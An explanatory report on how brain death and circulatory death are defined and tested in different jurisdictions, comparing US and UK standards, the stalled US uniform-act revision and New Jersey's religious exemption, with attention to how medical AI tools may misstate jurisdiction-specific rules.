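# How medical AI should handle different legal definitions of death

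## How death is defined and tested, and what people ask AI systems about it

A ventilator can keep a patient's lungs filling and heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. Doctors call this brain death, or death by neurological criteria, and in many countries they may declare the patient legally dead while the heart still beats. Some countries have no rule on brain death, and others allow the declaration only under certain conditions. Even countries that accept brain death differ on how much of the brain must have failed and how doctors should test for it, so whether a patient is legally dead can depend on where they are.

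Doctors in California declared Jahi McMath dead in 2013 because her brain had ceased to function. Her family moved her to New Jersey on a ventilator, and doctors there declared her dead again in 2018 because her circulation and breathing had stopped, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Death*. New Jersey's basic definition of death is much the same as California's. Its Declaration of Death Act also counts a person as dead after "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain", but the state has an exemption that bars doctors from declaring death by neurological criteria against the patient's religious beliefs.

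Until the 1950s, the definition of death was rarely in question because the brain and heart stopped within a short time of each other. A severe brain injury stopped the breathing and soon the heart, and the brain also died if the heart failed first. Mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep the heart beating after the brain had stopped working. Two French doctors described this state in 1959, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating it as a new criterion for death. The committee had practical reasons. Intensive care was expensive and did not help these patients, and surgeons had begun to transplant hearts, which risked a homicide charge under the old understanding of death.

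### Concept, criterion and test

Arguments about brain death often confuse three questions: what death is, which bodily change marks it, and how a doctor can tell that the change has happened. James Bernat, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert separated these questions in 1981, and most later writers have done the same.

The concept of death is what it means to die. For instance, it could mean that an organism has stopped functioning as an integrated whole, or that a person has permanently lost whatever made them a person. Defining the concept is mainly a task for philosophy. The criterion is a physical condition that a law can name, such as the loss of all brain functions, and lawyers and doctors decide it together. The tests are what a doctor does at the bedside to show that a patient meets the criterion, and they are purely a medical matter.

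People can object to the concept of death, the criterion or the test, and the right reply depends on which. A daughter who points out that her father's heart is still beating rejects the criterion. If she asks whether the sedatives had worn off before the examination, she is questioning the test, and a doctor can answer her from the chart. Someone who believes that death is the soul's departure from the body has a different concept of death from the neurologist's, but may still accept loss of brain function as the criterion the law should use.

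### The criteria in legal use

Circulatory death, the lasting stop of circulation and breathing, is the traditional standard and still covers the vast majority of deaths. Countries that accept brain death use one of two other standards for patients on ventilators. Under the whole-brain standard, a person is dead when all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem, have irreversibly ceased. The brainstem standard, which the United Kingdom and India use, requires only that the brainstem has irreversibly lost the functions needed for consciousness and breathing.

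American states base their legal definitions of death on the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980), a model statute for legislatures to copy. Under the act, a person is dead once circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or once there is "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain", which covers the brainstem too. Doctors must decide "in accordance with accepted medical standards". The drafters named no tests, so that doctors could improve them without new legislation. Pope reports in *Brain Death Statutes* that 40 of 56 US jurisdictions have adopted the act and that the other 16 have substantially similar rules.

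Doctors usually read the word "functions" in that text to mean things an examiner can observe, such as a reflex or a breath, rather than the activity of surviving groups of cells. There is an ongoing dispute in the United States over whether the usual tests establish the loss of *all* functions.

Christopher Pallis, the British neurologist who did most to defend the brainstem standard, argued that the capacity for consciousness and the drive to breathe both depend on the brainstem, and that nearly all signals between the brain and body pass through it. In practice, the brainstem and whole-brain standards almost always lead to the same diagnosis, because doctors examine the patient in the same way under either. The diagnoses differ in rare cases where a stroke or haemorrhage destroys the brainstem but spares the hemispheres above it. Many philosophers favour a higher-brain standard, under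 which a patient who has irreversibly lost the capacity for consciousness is dead even if they still breathe unaided, but no country's law accepts it.

People still disagree about whether loss of brain function is death itself or only a point after which treatment is useless. Defenders of the whole-brain standard argue that the brain regulates breathing, blood pressure, temperature and hormones, so when it fails the organism is dead, even though its organs may keep working. They also compare loss of brain function to decapitation. Few people would call a headless body kept going by machines a living person, they argue, and a body whose brain has no blood supply is in much the same condition.

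The neurologist Alan Shewmon has assembled the main evidence against the claim that the body needs the brain to work as an integrated whole. Bodies that met the whole-brain standard have healed wounds and fought infections, and a few have grown, gone through puberty or carried a pregnancy. Shewmon concludes that the brain improves the body's integration but is not its source. Some defenders of the standard answer that these processes are not integrative in the sense that matters. Robert Truog and colleagues accept more of the criticism. They hold that a patient who has irreversibly lost consciousness and breathing may count as dead in law without being biologically dead. In *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, Bernat (2023) reports that his lectures on brain death met nearly general acceptance among clinicians and major criticism among philosophers.

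### The bedside examination

*Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (Greer, Shemie and colleagues, 2020), the report of an expert panel called the World Brain Death Project, gives the most detailed international description of the examination. Most of the work is done before a clinician physically examines the patient.

Before testing, the doctor must know what caused the coma. The patient's history and brain scans must show an injury severe enough to destroy all brain function, such as a major haemorrhage or a long period without oxygen. The panel recommends waiting at least 24 hours after a cardiac arrest before testing.

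Next the doctor rules out anything that could mimic brain death. Sedatives are the most common concern, and one accepted method is to wait five elimination half-lives, by which time a healthy body has cleared about 97 per cent of the drug. Blood alcohol must be at or below 80 mg/dL. Muscle relaxants must have worn off, since a paralysed patient cannot respond. Cold also suppresses the brainstem's reflexes, so the body should be at 36 °C or warmer. Doctors also correct low blood pressure and severe chemical imbalances.

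In the examination itself, the examiner first confirms that the patient is in a coma, with no sign of arousal or awareness however strong the stimulus. The examiner then tests the brainstem reflexes, each of which depends on a different part of the brainstem.

- The pupils stay fixed at a middling or wide size when a bright light shines into each eye. Small pupils point to drugs or to locked-in syndrome, in which a paralysed patient is fully conscious.
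- The eyes do not move when the examiner turns the head briskly from side to side, or runs ice water into each ear for a minute.
- The eyelids do not move at the touch of a cotton swab on the cornea.
- Hard pressure on the face and limbs produces no grimace and no movement that comes from the brain.
- The patient neither gags when an instrument touches the back of the throat nor coughs when a suction tube goes deep into the windpipe.

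The body may still move after brain death, because the spinal cord can produce reflexes on its own. In *Brain Death*, a reference article for clinicians, Schiff (2026) advises warning relatives that the back may arch or the arms may bend after the ventilator is turned off. Doctors call this the Lazarus sign, and a family that has not heard of it may well think the patient is still alive.

The apnea test comes last because it can raise pressure inside the skull. The doctor gives pure oxygen for at least ten minutes, then stops the ventilator's breaths while oxygen continues to flow. Carbon dioxide in the blood builds up from a normal 35 to 45 mm Hg to at least 60, and blood pH falls below 7.30. Carbon dioxide normally drives breathing, so a working brainstem would respond with a breath. If the chest moves, the doctor stops the test and the patient is not brain dead. The doctor also stops if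 blood pressure or oxygen falls too far, and the result may then be inconclusive. If the patient shows no response in any of the tests, Greer and colleagues suggest recording the time of death as the moment the carbon dioxide reading reaches its target, unless local law sets a different time.

If an injury or an unstable heart makes part of the examination impossible, doctors use an ancillary test, usually a scan for blood flow to the brain. The panel sets a minimum of one complete examination for adults and two for children. Schiff's article, which draws on the 2023 American guideline, also accepts one for adults but recommends a second to reduce the risk of error.

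Families, and sometimes journalists, use "brain dead" for conditions other than brain death. A patient in a coma is neither awake nor aware, but may have reflexes, breathe unaided and recover. In the vegetative state, which neurologists now prefer to call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, the brainstem still works. The patient breathes unaided, sleeps and wakes, and may gag or cough, but shows no awareness. Such a patient is alive under every country's law. The American act's drafters explicitly excluded the persistent vegetative state from its definition of death.

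### Irreversible, permanent, and the dead donor rule

A loss is irreversible if nobody can undo it, and permanent if it will not reverse by itself and nobody will try to reverse it. Alexander Capron, who directed the staff of the presidential commission behind the American act, told Bernat that the people who wrote it had used the two words interchangeably and had meant "permanent".

When the heart of a patient who has refused resuscitation stops, a team with a bypass machine might still restore circulation for some minutes, so the loss is not yet irreversible in the strict sense. It becomes permanent once the heart can no longer restart unaided, because nobody will intervene. Critics such as the philosopher Don Marquis object that defining death by permanence confuses a decision with a fact. Two patients could be in the same physical state, but one would be dead because staff will not intervene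 and the other alive because staff are fetching a defibrillator. Supporters of permanence answer that it describes how doctors have always declared death, and that waiting for strict irreversibility would not benefit the patient.

The choice between "permanent" and "irreversible" matters for organ donation because of the dead donor rule, under which vital organs may be taken only from someone already dead, and taking them must not cause the death. A surgeon who removes organs minutes after the heart stops follows the rule if the test is "permanent" but may break it if the test is "irreversible", which is one reason waiting times differ between countries. In *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026) polled about 42 experts from 18 countries for the European Society for Organ Transplantation. At least three quarters agreed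 that "permanent" means the lost function will not resume on its own and will not be restored by intervention, and that the dead donor rule should be applied strictly, so that organ removal may not start before death even if a dying patient wants it to.

### How much practice varies

*Brain death declaration* (Wahlster, Wijdicks and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2013 survey of doctors in 91 countries. Seventy per cent knew of a legal provision for brain death in their country, and 77 per cent reported a protocol at their institution. Protocols were more common in richer countries, existing in 22 per cent of low-income, 50 per cent of lower-middle-income, 85 per cent of upper-middle-income and 97 per cent of high-income countries. Where there was no protocol, doctors mostly blamed a lack of intensive care or expertise. Legal provisions existed in 83 per cent of countries with an organised transplant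 network and 24 per cent of those without one.

The survey relies on what individual doctors reported, in English, often from a large city hospital. When asked whether brain death "equates to cardiac death", 57 per cent answered no. This result is easy to over-read, because while some of them may doubt that brain death is death, others may have meant only that the two are different ways of dying.

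Lewis, Bakkar and colleagues (2020) produced a newer count, based on documents, in *Determination of death by neurologic criteria around the world*. They reached contacts in 136 countries between January 2018 and April 2019 and found official national protocols in 83 (61 per cent). This is lower than the 2013 figure of 77 per cent but does not indicate a decline, since a hospital can have its own protocol in a country that has no national one. Of 78 distinct protocols, 91 per cent mentioned the apnea test, 79 per cent the cough reflex and only 28 per cent a painful stimulus to the limbs. Twenty-eight per cent required an ancillary test every time. According to the review *Brain death: a clinical overview*, 87 per cent of these protocols followed the whole-brain standard and 14 per cent referred to brainstem death.

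Requirements vary widely across Asia and the Pacific. Of 37 countries whose contacts replied in the same period, 24 had a protocol. Israel and Kazakhstan required one examination, Vietnam three and Mongolia four. China required two ancillary tests for every determination, while most of the region required none. *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* (2020) finds a different set of rules in each of the 24 countries it compares, with up to six physicians involved in South Korea and one needed in Sweden.

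The World Brain Death Project aimed to reduce these differences. Its panel reviewed more than 700 articles but found no large trials, so it relied on expert consensus. It proposed minimum criteria that any country could adopt and a single definition of brain death as the complete and permanent loss of brain function, shown by unresponsive coma and the loss of brainstem reflexes and independent breathing. It also suggested dropping the labels "whole brain death" and "brainstem death". The panel could not change the law, and it told clinicians to follow the standards of their own jurisdiction.

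Six years later, experts still agree more on principle than on practice. Those polled by Procaccio and colleagues endorsed the value of one worldwide definition of death, based on the permanent absence of brain function. They did not agree on the exact definition that countries should enact, and they reached no consensus on several practical points, such as what a doctor should examine after the heart has stopped for five minutes. An AI system that quotes the international consensus to a family has therefore not told them the law where they live.

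### What people ask, and who is asking

Three questions about these patients sound alike but have different answers. One is whether the person is dead, which depends on the local criterion, any exemption, and whether a qualified doctor has completed the examination. People who know the term "brain death" may still not accept that it means death. In a 2025 survey, *Attitudes toward organ donation among university students in the United Arab Emirates*, 83.7 per cent of students were familiar with the term, but only 42.8 per cent accepted that it meant death. The main reason for rejecting it was that the heart was still beating.

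Another question is whether ventilator support may stop. Knowing whether the patient is legally dead often does not settle this, though people tend to assume it does. Doctors may withdraw support from a living patient whose outlook is hopeless, if local law and practice allow it. *Brain death and postmortem organ donation* (2018) surveyed 67 hospital centres in Europe and Israel about whether a patient who could not donate organs had to be declared brain dead before support was withdrawn. In 61 per cent of centres, a very poor prognosis could be enough. This was true of all eight British centres and neither of the two Israeli ones. A hospital may also keep supporting a patient who is legally dead, usually because of a planned organ donation, a pregnancy, or a family's objection, according to Greer and colleagues. Rules that make hospitals take such an objection into account, usually by continuing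 support for a short time, are known as accommodation.

Under the dead donor rule, surgeons can take organs only after a lawful declaration of death. The donor or the family must also have agreed to donation under the applicable consent rules. To protect the organs, doctors normally keep the ventilator running after brain death until surgery. A relative who sees this may reasonably wonder whether the patient is really dead.

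Who is asking matters as much as what they ask. A clinical system is an AI tool that health professionals use inside a hospital or donation service. Its users are trained and its location is known, so its designers can load the local protocol. Researchers already test language models on patients similar to those in this section. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), Kuo, Chen and colleagues had models predict which intensive care patients would die after a brain haemorrhage. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026), a ChatGPT model predicted a dangerous complication of a burst brain aneurysm at least as well as two experienced specialists on the main analysis, but its stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. Predicting that a patient will die differs from determining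 that a patient has died, and a family discussing withdrawal of support needs to know which a machine has done.

A consumer assistant, a general or health chatbot that the public uses directly, has much less context. Its user may be a nurse, a student or a patient's son, who may write "brain dead" when the doctors said "coma". Advice that suits one of them may not suit another. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024) tested two models of that time on emergencies and sorted their advice by the reader it suited. For a cardiac arrest, Llama-3 suggested calling emergency services, which anyone can do, and inserting an intravenous catheter, which only a trained clinician should do. Users who ask about death also often don't mention a country, so the assistant must ask, cover several possibilities, or fall back on a jurisdictional default,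 the country or state whose rules a model assumes when nobody has named one.

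## Whole-brain death in the United States and brainstem death in the United Kingdom

Britain's brainstem standard and the American whole-brain standard lead to different conclusions about a few patients in whom some parts of the brain have stopped working and others have not. American doctors and lawyers disagree about whether some of these patients, whose brains still release hormones, are legally dead.

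### What each country requires

No act of Parliament defines death in the UK. Doctors take their definition from *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death*, which the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges publishes. The current edition took effect on 1 January 2025. The code's legal force comes from court rulings. The House of Lords recognised brainstem death as legal death in 1993, the Court of Appeal did so again in 2020 and 2023, and the courts have repeatedly treated the royal colleges' codes as the authority on how to diagnose it.

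Under the code, a person is dead once they have permanently lost both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. Permanent loss of brainstem function removes both, so it is sufficient for death. The same definition covers a patient whose heart has stopped, because the brainstem then fails too, whereas the American act defines circulatory death separately. The royal colleges acknowledge that some brain functions may continue after the diagnosis, but claim that none of them amounts to consciousness or an ability to feel.

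The American checklist is a consensus guideline that the American Academy of Neurology (AAN) issued in October 2023 with societies for paediatrics, neurosurgery and critical care. Guideline Central's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2023) reproduces its recommendations. American clinicians should follow them unless local, state or federal law requires otherwise.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
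|---|---|---|
| Who examines an adult | Two doctors, each fully registered for more than five years, at least one a consultant | One trained and credentialed clinician; a second is optional |
| How often | Two full sets of tests, including two apnoea tests | One examination and one apnoea test |
| Children | Same as adults from age two; below that, 24 hours between sets | Two clinicians examine separately, at least 12 hours apart |
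| Shortest wait | 6 hours after the last reflex or breath; 24 hours if the brain lost its oxygen supply | Long enough to rule out recovery; 24 hours if the brain lost its oxygen supply |
| Surgeon has removed part of the skull to relieve pressure | Add an ancillary test | No ancillary test for this reason alone |
| Sedatives may still be acting | Add an ancillary test | Wait; an ancillary test is no substitute |
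| Time of death | End of the second set of tests | When the final apnoea test's blood result comes back |

In both countries, doctors need an ordinary CT or MRI scan before they start testing for death. Families can easily confuse this with the ancillary scan for blood flow, which neither country uses routinely. When doctors do need a blood-flow scan, a British consensus guideline supports CT angiography, which tracks dye through the brain's arteries, for adults, but American clinicians should not use it for this purpose at all.

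In other ways the two examinations have become more similar. *Death using Neurological Criteria (DNC)* (2024), a summary by Britain's Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine (FICM), lists the apnoea test and the time of death among the code's major changes. Carbon dioxide in the patient's blood must now reach 8.0 kPa and rise by at least 2.7 kPa, the same targets as the American 60 and 20 mm Hg. The 2008 code required a rise of only about 0.5 kPa, from a higher starting point. The royal colleges changed the test mainly to match practice abroad. They had no safety concerns about the old test, which almost always reached the new targets.

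British doctors also used to record the time of death as the end of the first set of tests, once the second set had confirmed the result. The royal colleges found no other country that required two sets and did this. The new rule uses the end of the second set, which relatives often watch, so they can be present at the recorded time of death.

### A patient whose brainstem alone has failed

Suppose a haemorrhage has destroyed a woman's brainstem. The bleeding stayed in the posterior fossa, the compartment at the back of the skull that holds the brainstem and cerebellum. Blood still flows through her cerebral hemispheres, and an EEG detects some electrical activity there. She is in a deep coma, has no brainstem reflexes and does not breathe.

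In Britain, doctors can diagnose her as dead even if the injury is confined to her brainstem, provided that they are sure the loss is permanent. Under the code, they should first get an MRI scan to see the extent of the damage, agree as a team that no treatment would help her, and wait long enough to rule out recovery. Two doctors then carry out both sets of tests. If she shows no response, she is dead when the second set ends. Activity in her hemispheres does not change this, because the code does not require every function of the brain to have stopped.

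In the United States, her doctors should not begin testing for brain death. Under the 2023 guideline, clinicians should first make sure that an injury in the posterior fossa has also caused catastrophic damage to the hemispheres, and that the damage shows on a conventional scan. Her injury does not meet these conditions, so she is legally alive, and her family and doctors have to decide about her treatment as they would for any other patient with a hopeless outlook. They may well stop the ventilator, and she would then die when her circulation stopped. Until then, the dead donor rule forbids surgeons to take her vital organs.

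The difference may not last. The royal colleges note that damage often spreads from the posterior fossa to the hemispheres. Once it has, American doctors can test her for brain death too. She would then count as dead in both countries, but British doctors might have recorded an earlier time of death.

The British rule depends on the claim that the hemispheres cannot support any consciousness without a working brainstem, which no bedside test can check directly in a patient who cannot respond. American doctors don't have to rely on that claim when only the brainstem has failed, but they must keep treating the patient as alive even though she will never wake or breathe on her own.

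### A patient whose hypothalamus still works

Suppose a man has been in a coma since a cardiac arrest. The damage is spread across his whole brain, and he does not respond to any bedside test, including the apnoea test. But his urine output is normal.

That matters because of the hypothalamus, a small region just above the brainstem. It produces vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Without it, patients pass litres of dilute urine and their blood sodium rises, a condition called diabetes insipidus. Intensive care nurses measure urine closely, so anyone reading this man's chart could suspect from his urine output that part of his brain still works.

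British doctors would declare him dead. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges lists diabetes insipidus among the conditions likely to accompany brainstem failure, but doctors do not need to find it. They are concerned that a severe hormonal or chemical disturbance might itself be suppressing the brainstem, so they correct it or consider an ancillary test.

American doctors following the 2023 guideline could also declare him dead, because one recommendation allows them to determine brain death "despite evidence of neuroendocrine function", meaning the brain's control of hormones. But most state laws follow the uniform act and require the irreversible loss of "all functions of the entire brain". The hypothalamus is part of the brain, and keeping the body's water in balance looks like a function, so the man is alive on a plain reading of the statute.

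### The dispute over hormone function

Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty (2025) take that plain reading in *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*. They argue that a professional society can advise doctors on how to test for death but cannot change what the legislature told them to test for. In their view, a doctor who declares this man dead has misdiagnosed him and broken state law, and if the man is an organ donor, he dies from the operation.

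They cite estimates that between 9 and 90 per cent of patients declared brain dead retain some function in the hypothalamus. This wide range gives little idea of how common the problem is, but even 9 per cent is too high to dismiss. They also object to the guideline's use of "permanent" in place of the statute's "irreversible".

They propose keeping the law and improving the testing, for example by having hospitals also check the hypothalamus. DeCock and Feikles (2025) support them in a commentary, *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, and add that doubts about brain death are no longer fringe. The American College of Physicians has also called for better tests under the existing definition.

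Defenders of the guideline cite the act's reference to "accepted medical standards", which some neurologists take to mean the AAN's guideline. This defence is incomplete, because the phrase governs how doctors establish that all functions have ceased, and it is hard to read it as permission to leave one out. The defence is much stronger in Nevada, where the legislature wrote the AAN's guidelines into state law after a court case over the same phrase.

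According to an archived chapter on brain death in the medical reference StatPearls, the AAN's position is that preserved hormone function "is not inconsistent with the whole brain standard of death". By contrast, Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that in 2019 the AAN acknowledged that patients with preserved hormone function do not meet the legal definition, but argued that the law should make an exception because they are beyond recovery. They say the AAN left out this acknowledgement in 2023.

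Some defenders argue that a leftover function counts only if it is critical to the organism or observable by a clinician, and that hormone release is neither. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* (2021) disputes this. A pupil's reaction to light contributes less to keeping the body working as a whole than hormonal control of its water balance, yet a single reactive pupil rules out brain death. Clinicians can also observe hormone control at the bedside by noticing that the patient is not passing huge amounts of urine. The objection succeeds against the claim that only observable functions matter, but it is weaker against a defence based on what the reflexes reveal. Doctors test the pupils because a reaction would show that part of the brainstem is alive, and a patient needs the brainstem to wake or breathe. However, that defence is close to the British standard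 and does not appear in the American statute.

Neither side expects the man to recover. *Brain Death Toolkit Foreword* (Greer, Varelas and colleagues, 2024), the introduction to training materials by four of the guideline's authors, states that the concept of brain death "has stood the test of time" and that guidelines have become more rigorous. For years the AAN maintained that no patient correctly declared brain dead under its criteria had regained brain function. Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that the AAN conceded two mistaken diagnoses in 2023.

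Another worry is that doctors do not perform the existing tests properly. Fitzsimmons and colleagues cite a simulation in which trainee doctors examined a mannequin. Only 39 per cent considered drugs and other factors that can mimic brain death, and 43.8 per cent noticed the mannequin breathing during the apnoea test. In a survey of physicians at academic medical centres, a quarter reported following the AAN's guidelines, and 28.3 per cent said they would order an ancillary test if a patient breathed during the apnoea test, although a breath already rules out brain death. Trainees in a simulation may do worse than experienced doctors at a bedside, but the survey covered doctors who perform these examinations. Adding a hormone test would not fix such mistakes. They would be just as dangerous under the brainstem standard, though the British requirement for two doctors and two sets of tests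 offers some protection.

American law is also unsettled on whether doctors need the family's consent to test for brain death. Under the guideline, doctors should try to inform the family first but do not need consent unless state law or hospital policy requires it. Courts in Virginia and Nevada have agreed that consent is not needed. Courts in Montana and Kansas have held that the apnoea test requires consent, and most states have not addressed the question.

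### The attempt to revise the uniform act

The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the 1980 act under an earlier name, set out to close the gap between the act and medical practice. Its drafting committee received very different proposals. Ariane Lewis, a neurologist and co-author of the 2023 guideline, and colleagues wanted the act to allow doctors to declare death even if the brain still regulates hormones. Another group proposed defining brain death as a brain injury that permanently ends consciousness, unaided breathing and brainstem reflexes. This is close to the British definition, and the woman with the destroyed brainstem might be dead under it. Some wanted to keep the act's wording but require better tests, and others wanted to stop treating brain death as biological death.

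In June 2023 the Uniform Law Commission circulated a discussion draft, *Uniform Determination of Death Act (20__)* (2023), for its annual meeting in Honolulu, with a warning on the cover that neither the commission nor the drafting committee had approved the text. According to Fitzsimmons and colleagues, a draft from this process would have made the AAN's guidelines the new model law. DeCock, who attended as an observer, and Feikles report that 82 per cent of organisations' comments opposed the AAN's preferred standard. That figure counts a small advocacy group the same as a large medical society, so it is a poor measure of medical opinion, but it does show that the committee had little agreement to work with.

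Accounts of the failure differ. DeCock and Feikles write that participants dismissed stricter testing because it would reduce the supply of organs. They are committed critics of the AAN's position, so this is one side's recollection of the debate. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, gives a more fundamental cause. In its account, the 1980 act rested on the belief that the body soon dies once the brain stops integrating it. During the deliberations it became clear that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis, and the commissioners could not agree on what should follow from that.

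The committee stopped work in 2023, and the AAN published its guideline that October. *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024), an editorial by the committee's chair, vice chair and reporter, describes the effort as "now paused". It shows no sign of resuming. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced seven new committees, none of which concerns death. The 1980 wording remains the model for state law, and the guideline still permits declarations of death that this wording appears to forbid.

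### How an AI system can get this wrong

A language model can easily miss these differences because British and American sources use the same vocabulary and describe nearly the same examination. Suppose a man asks a consumer assistant whether doctors can declare his father brain dead after one examination. The American guideline allows this, although state law or hospital policy may require more, but in Britain one examination is not enough. If the assistant gives a British family the American answer, it may reassure them about a diagnosis that is only half finished. Giving an American family the British answer could convince them that the hospital had skipped a test.

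A definition can mislead even when it is quoted accurately. "Brain death means that all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped" is close to the wording of the American act, but it is not the British standard. A family in Leeds who were told this and later learned that the woman's hemispheres still had blood flow would have good reason to think her doctors had made a mistake. In Ohio, the same sentence may state the law fairly and still be untrue of the man with the working hypothalamus, as his daughter could discover from his urine chart if she is a nurse.

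Outdated texts add to the problem. The StatPearls chapter still gives the British time of death as the end of the first set of tests, which was correct until the end of 2024. The unapproved American draft of 2023 is still online and is set out like a statute. A clinical system that uses a stored copy of a checklist can also go out of date. Doctors must use the latest version of FICM's *Form for the Diagnosis of Death using Neurological Criteria* (2025), even when a hospital has copied the form into its electronic records. Software that still applied the 2008 figures could accept an apnoea test in which carbon dioxide rose by 0.6 kPa, less than a quarter of the rise now required in Britain.

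## New Jersey's religious exemption and other state rules on support after brain death

New Jersey is the only state where a patient who shows no brain function on any test can still be legally alive because of their religious beliefs. New York, California and Illinois require hospitals to accommodate religious objections, and the remaining states leave the matter to hospitals and courts.

### What the New Jersey act requires

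Brain death entered New Jersey law through a dispute over a family's request to turn off a ventilator. Jeffrey Strachan, aged 20, had shot himself in the head, and doctors told his parents that his brain was dead. His parents declined to donate his organs and asked the hospital to stop the ventilator. The hospital had no procedure for this and took three days to act, according to the New Jersey Law Revision Commission's *Final Report Relating to New Jersey Declaration of Death Act* (2013). In 1988 the state's Supreme Court accepted brain death as legal death and agreed that the hospital had wrongly kept his body.

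Governor Thomas Kean vetoed the uniform act because it made no allowance for religious objections, as Son and Setta (2018) report in *Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases*. The state's bioethics commission drafted a different bill, arguing that the definition of death should rest on scientific knowledge but is still a choice society makes, partly under the influence of religion. The bill became law in 1991 with bipartisan support.

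Under the exemption in section 26:6A-5 of the *New Jersey Declaration of Death Act*, a physician may not declare death by neurological criteria if there is "reason to believe" that this would violate the patient's personal religious beliefs. The physician does not need proof, a signed directive or a letter from clergy, and the act does not list which religions qualify. A doctor who follows the act in good faith is immune from civil and criminal liability.

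The information can come from the patient's medical records, a relative, or anyone else who knows the patient's religious beliefs, such as a friend or a rabbi. It must concern the patient's own beliefs, so a devout son cannot use the exemption for a father who had no objection to brain death, though a doctor may find it hard to tell whose beliefs the son is describing. The act's wording covers only religious objections.

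When the exemption applies, only circulatory death counts as legal death, and it determines the time of death. Without it, the time of death would be when the final examination or confirmatory test ended, which could be weeks or months earlier.

The section does not mention ventilators, but because the patient is still legally alive under it, the hospital cannot stop support on the grounds that the patient is dead. *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* (Ludka, Hurse and Brummett, 2025) describes the section as the only American statute that requires hospitals to continue support indefinitely.

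Another section bars insurers, health plans, hospitals and government authorities from denying coverage "solely because of" the patient's religious beliefs about neurological criteria. The commission wanted to avoid a repeat of *Cavagnaro v. Hanover Insurance Co.*, in which a court held that ventilator support for a brain-dead patient awaiting possible organ donation was not medical treatment, and left the family with the bill. The word "solely" seems to let an insurer refuse coverage for other reasons, such as a spending limit that applies to every policyholder.

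The exemption reads the same today as it did in 1991. As of January 2025, the state's medical regulations repeated it almost word for word in the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Exemption to accommodate personal religious beliefs*.

### How often families use the exemption

The act directs the state health department to set up rules for collecting annual reports from hospitals, but Son and Setta found that hospitals kept no official count of exemptions. They relied instead on the memories of the people they interviewed. They contacted 53 hospital chaplains and heads of bioethics committees in New Jersey, of whom 19 agreed to a telephone interview and 18 completed it. They asked how many exemptions each person's hospital had seen in the past five years, which religion the patients belonged to, and whether the hospital had refused any requests.

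Thirteen people reported no exemptions. The other five reported about 30 to 36 between them, and nobody knew of a refusal. Three of the five said the patients were Orthodox Jews, one gave non-religious reasons and one did not know. The three who mentioned Orthodox Judaism worked in counties with some of the state's largest Orthodox communities, where families and rabbis may be more likely to know about the law. Four of the 19 people interviewed had never heard of the exemption, although families might well ask them for advice about it.

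The total comes to six or seven exemptions a year in the hospitals covered. The figure for the whole state is probably higher, because about two thirds of the people contacted did not take part and some of those who did had been in their jobs for less than five years. Still, the study is some evidence against the fear that an exemption would fill intensive care units with brain-dead patients. It has no data on how long the patients stayed on ventilators or what their care cost. The non-religious case suggests that at least one hospital did not look closely at the reason for an objection.

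### Accommodation in New York, California and Illinois

New York decided against an exemption. In 1986 the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law advised the state not to create a formal exception to brain death, but said that hospitals should try to accommodate religious and moral objections. One member, Rabbi J. David Bleich, did not join the recommendation. State regulations now require every hospital to have a written procedure for "reasonable accommodation".

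The New York State Department of Health's *Guidelines for Determining Brain Death* (2011) describe the state's accommodation rule, which covers moral as well as religious objections, so more people can object than in New Jersey. Either the patient must have objected while still able to make decisions, or the person now deciding for the patient must object. Hospitals need not accommodate relatives who object only because they cannot accept that the patient has died or think the doctors did the tests badly, though staff should treat them with sensitivity. Each hospital decides what accommodation to offer and may set a time limit.

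The guidelines are less clear about whether the patient is legally dead during the accommodation, which they place after the tests but before the doctor certifies brain death. *Reasonable Accommodation of Religious or Moral Objection to Brain Death* (2019) points out that accommodation can mean continuing some support after the determination of death or delaying the declaration. The New Jersey Law Revision Commission described New York's rule as "a similar exception" to New Jersey's, which is misleading because a New York hospital can eventually certify brain death despite the objection.

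California Health and Safety Code § 1254.4 requires hospitals to give families a "reasonably brief period" after the declaration of death, enough time to gather relatives at the bedside. During this period, the hospital has to continue only the heart and lung support that doctors had already ordered. If the family raises special religious or cultural concerns, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to accommodate them, but it must also consider other patients who urgently need care. Families who think the hospital gave them too little time cannot sue under this section.

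Illinois's law on the subject, *Time of death; patient's religious beliefs*, is a single sentence in the Illinois Compiled Statutes. It requires hospitals to have policies that let staff take a patient's religious beliefs into account when documenting the time of death. It does not mention ventilators or how long any accommodation should last, so a family that reads online that Illinois is an "accommodation state" could easily expect more than the law provides.

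### States with no rule of their own

Elsewhere, hospitals decide how to respond to objections. The Neurocritical Care Society's *“Reasonable Accommodation” After Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2026) cites a review of 331 hospital protocols, nearly 80 per cent of which had no advice on what to do when a family objects. Among the hospitals with a policy, some continued support for less than 24 hours and others until the heart stopped.

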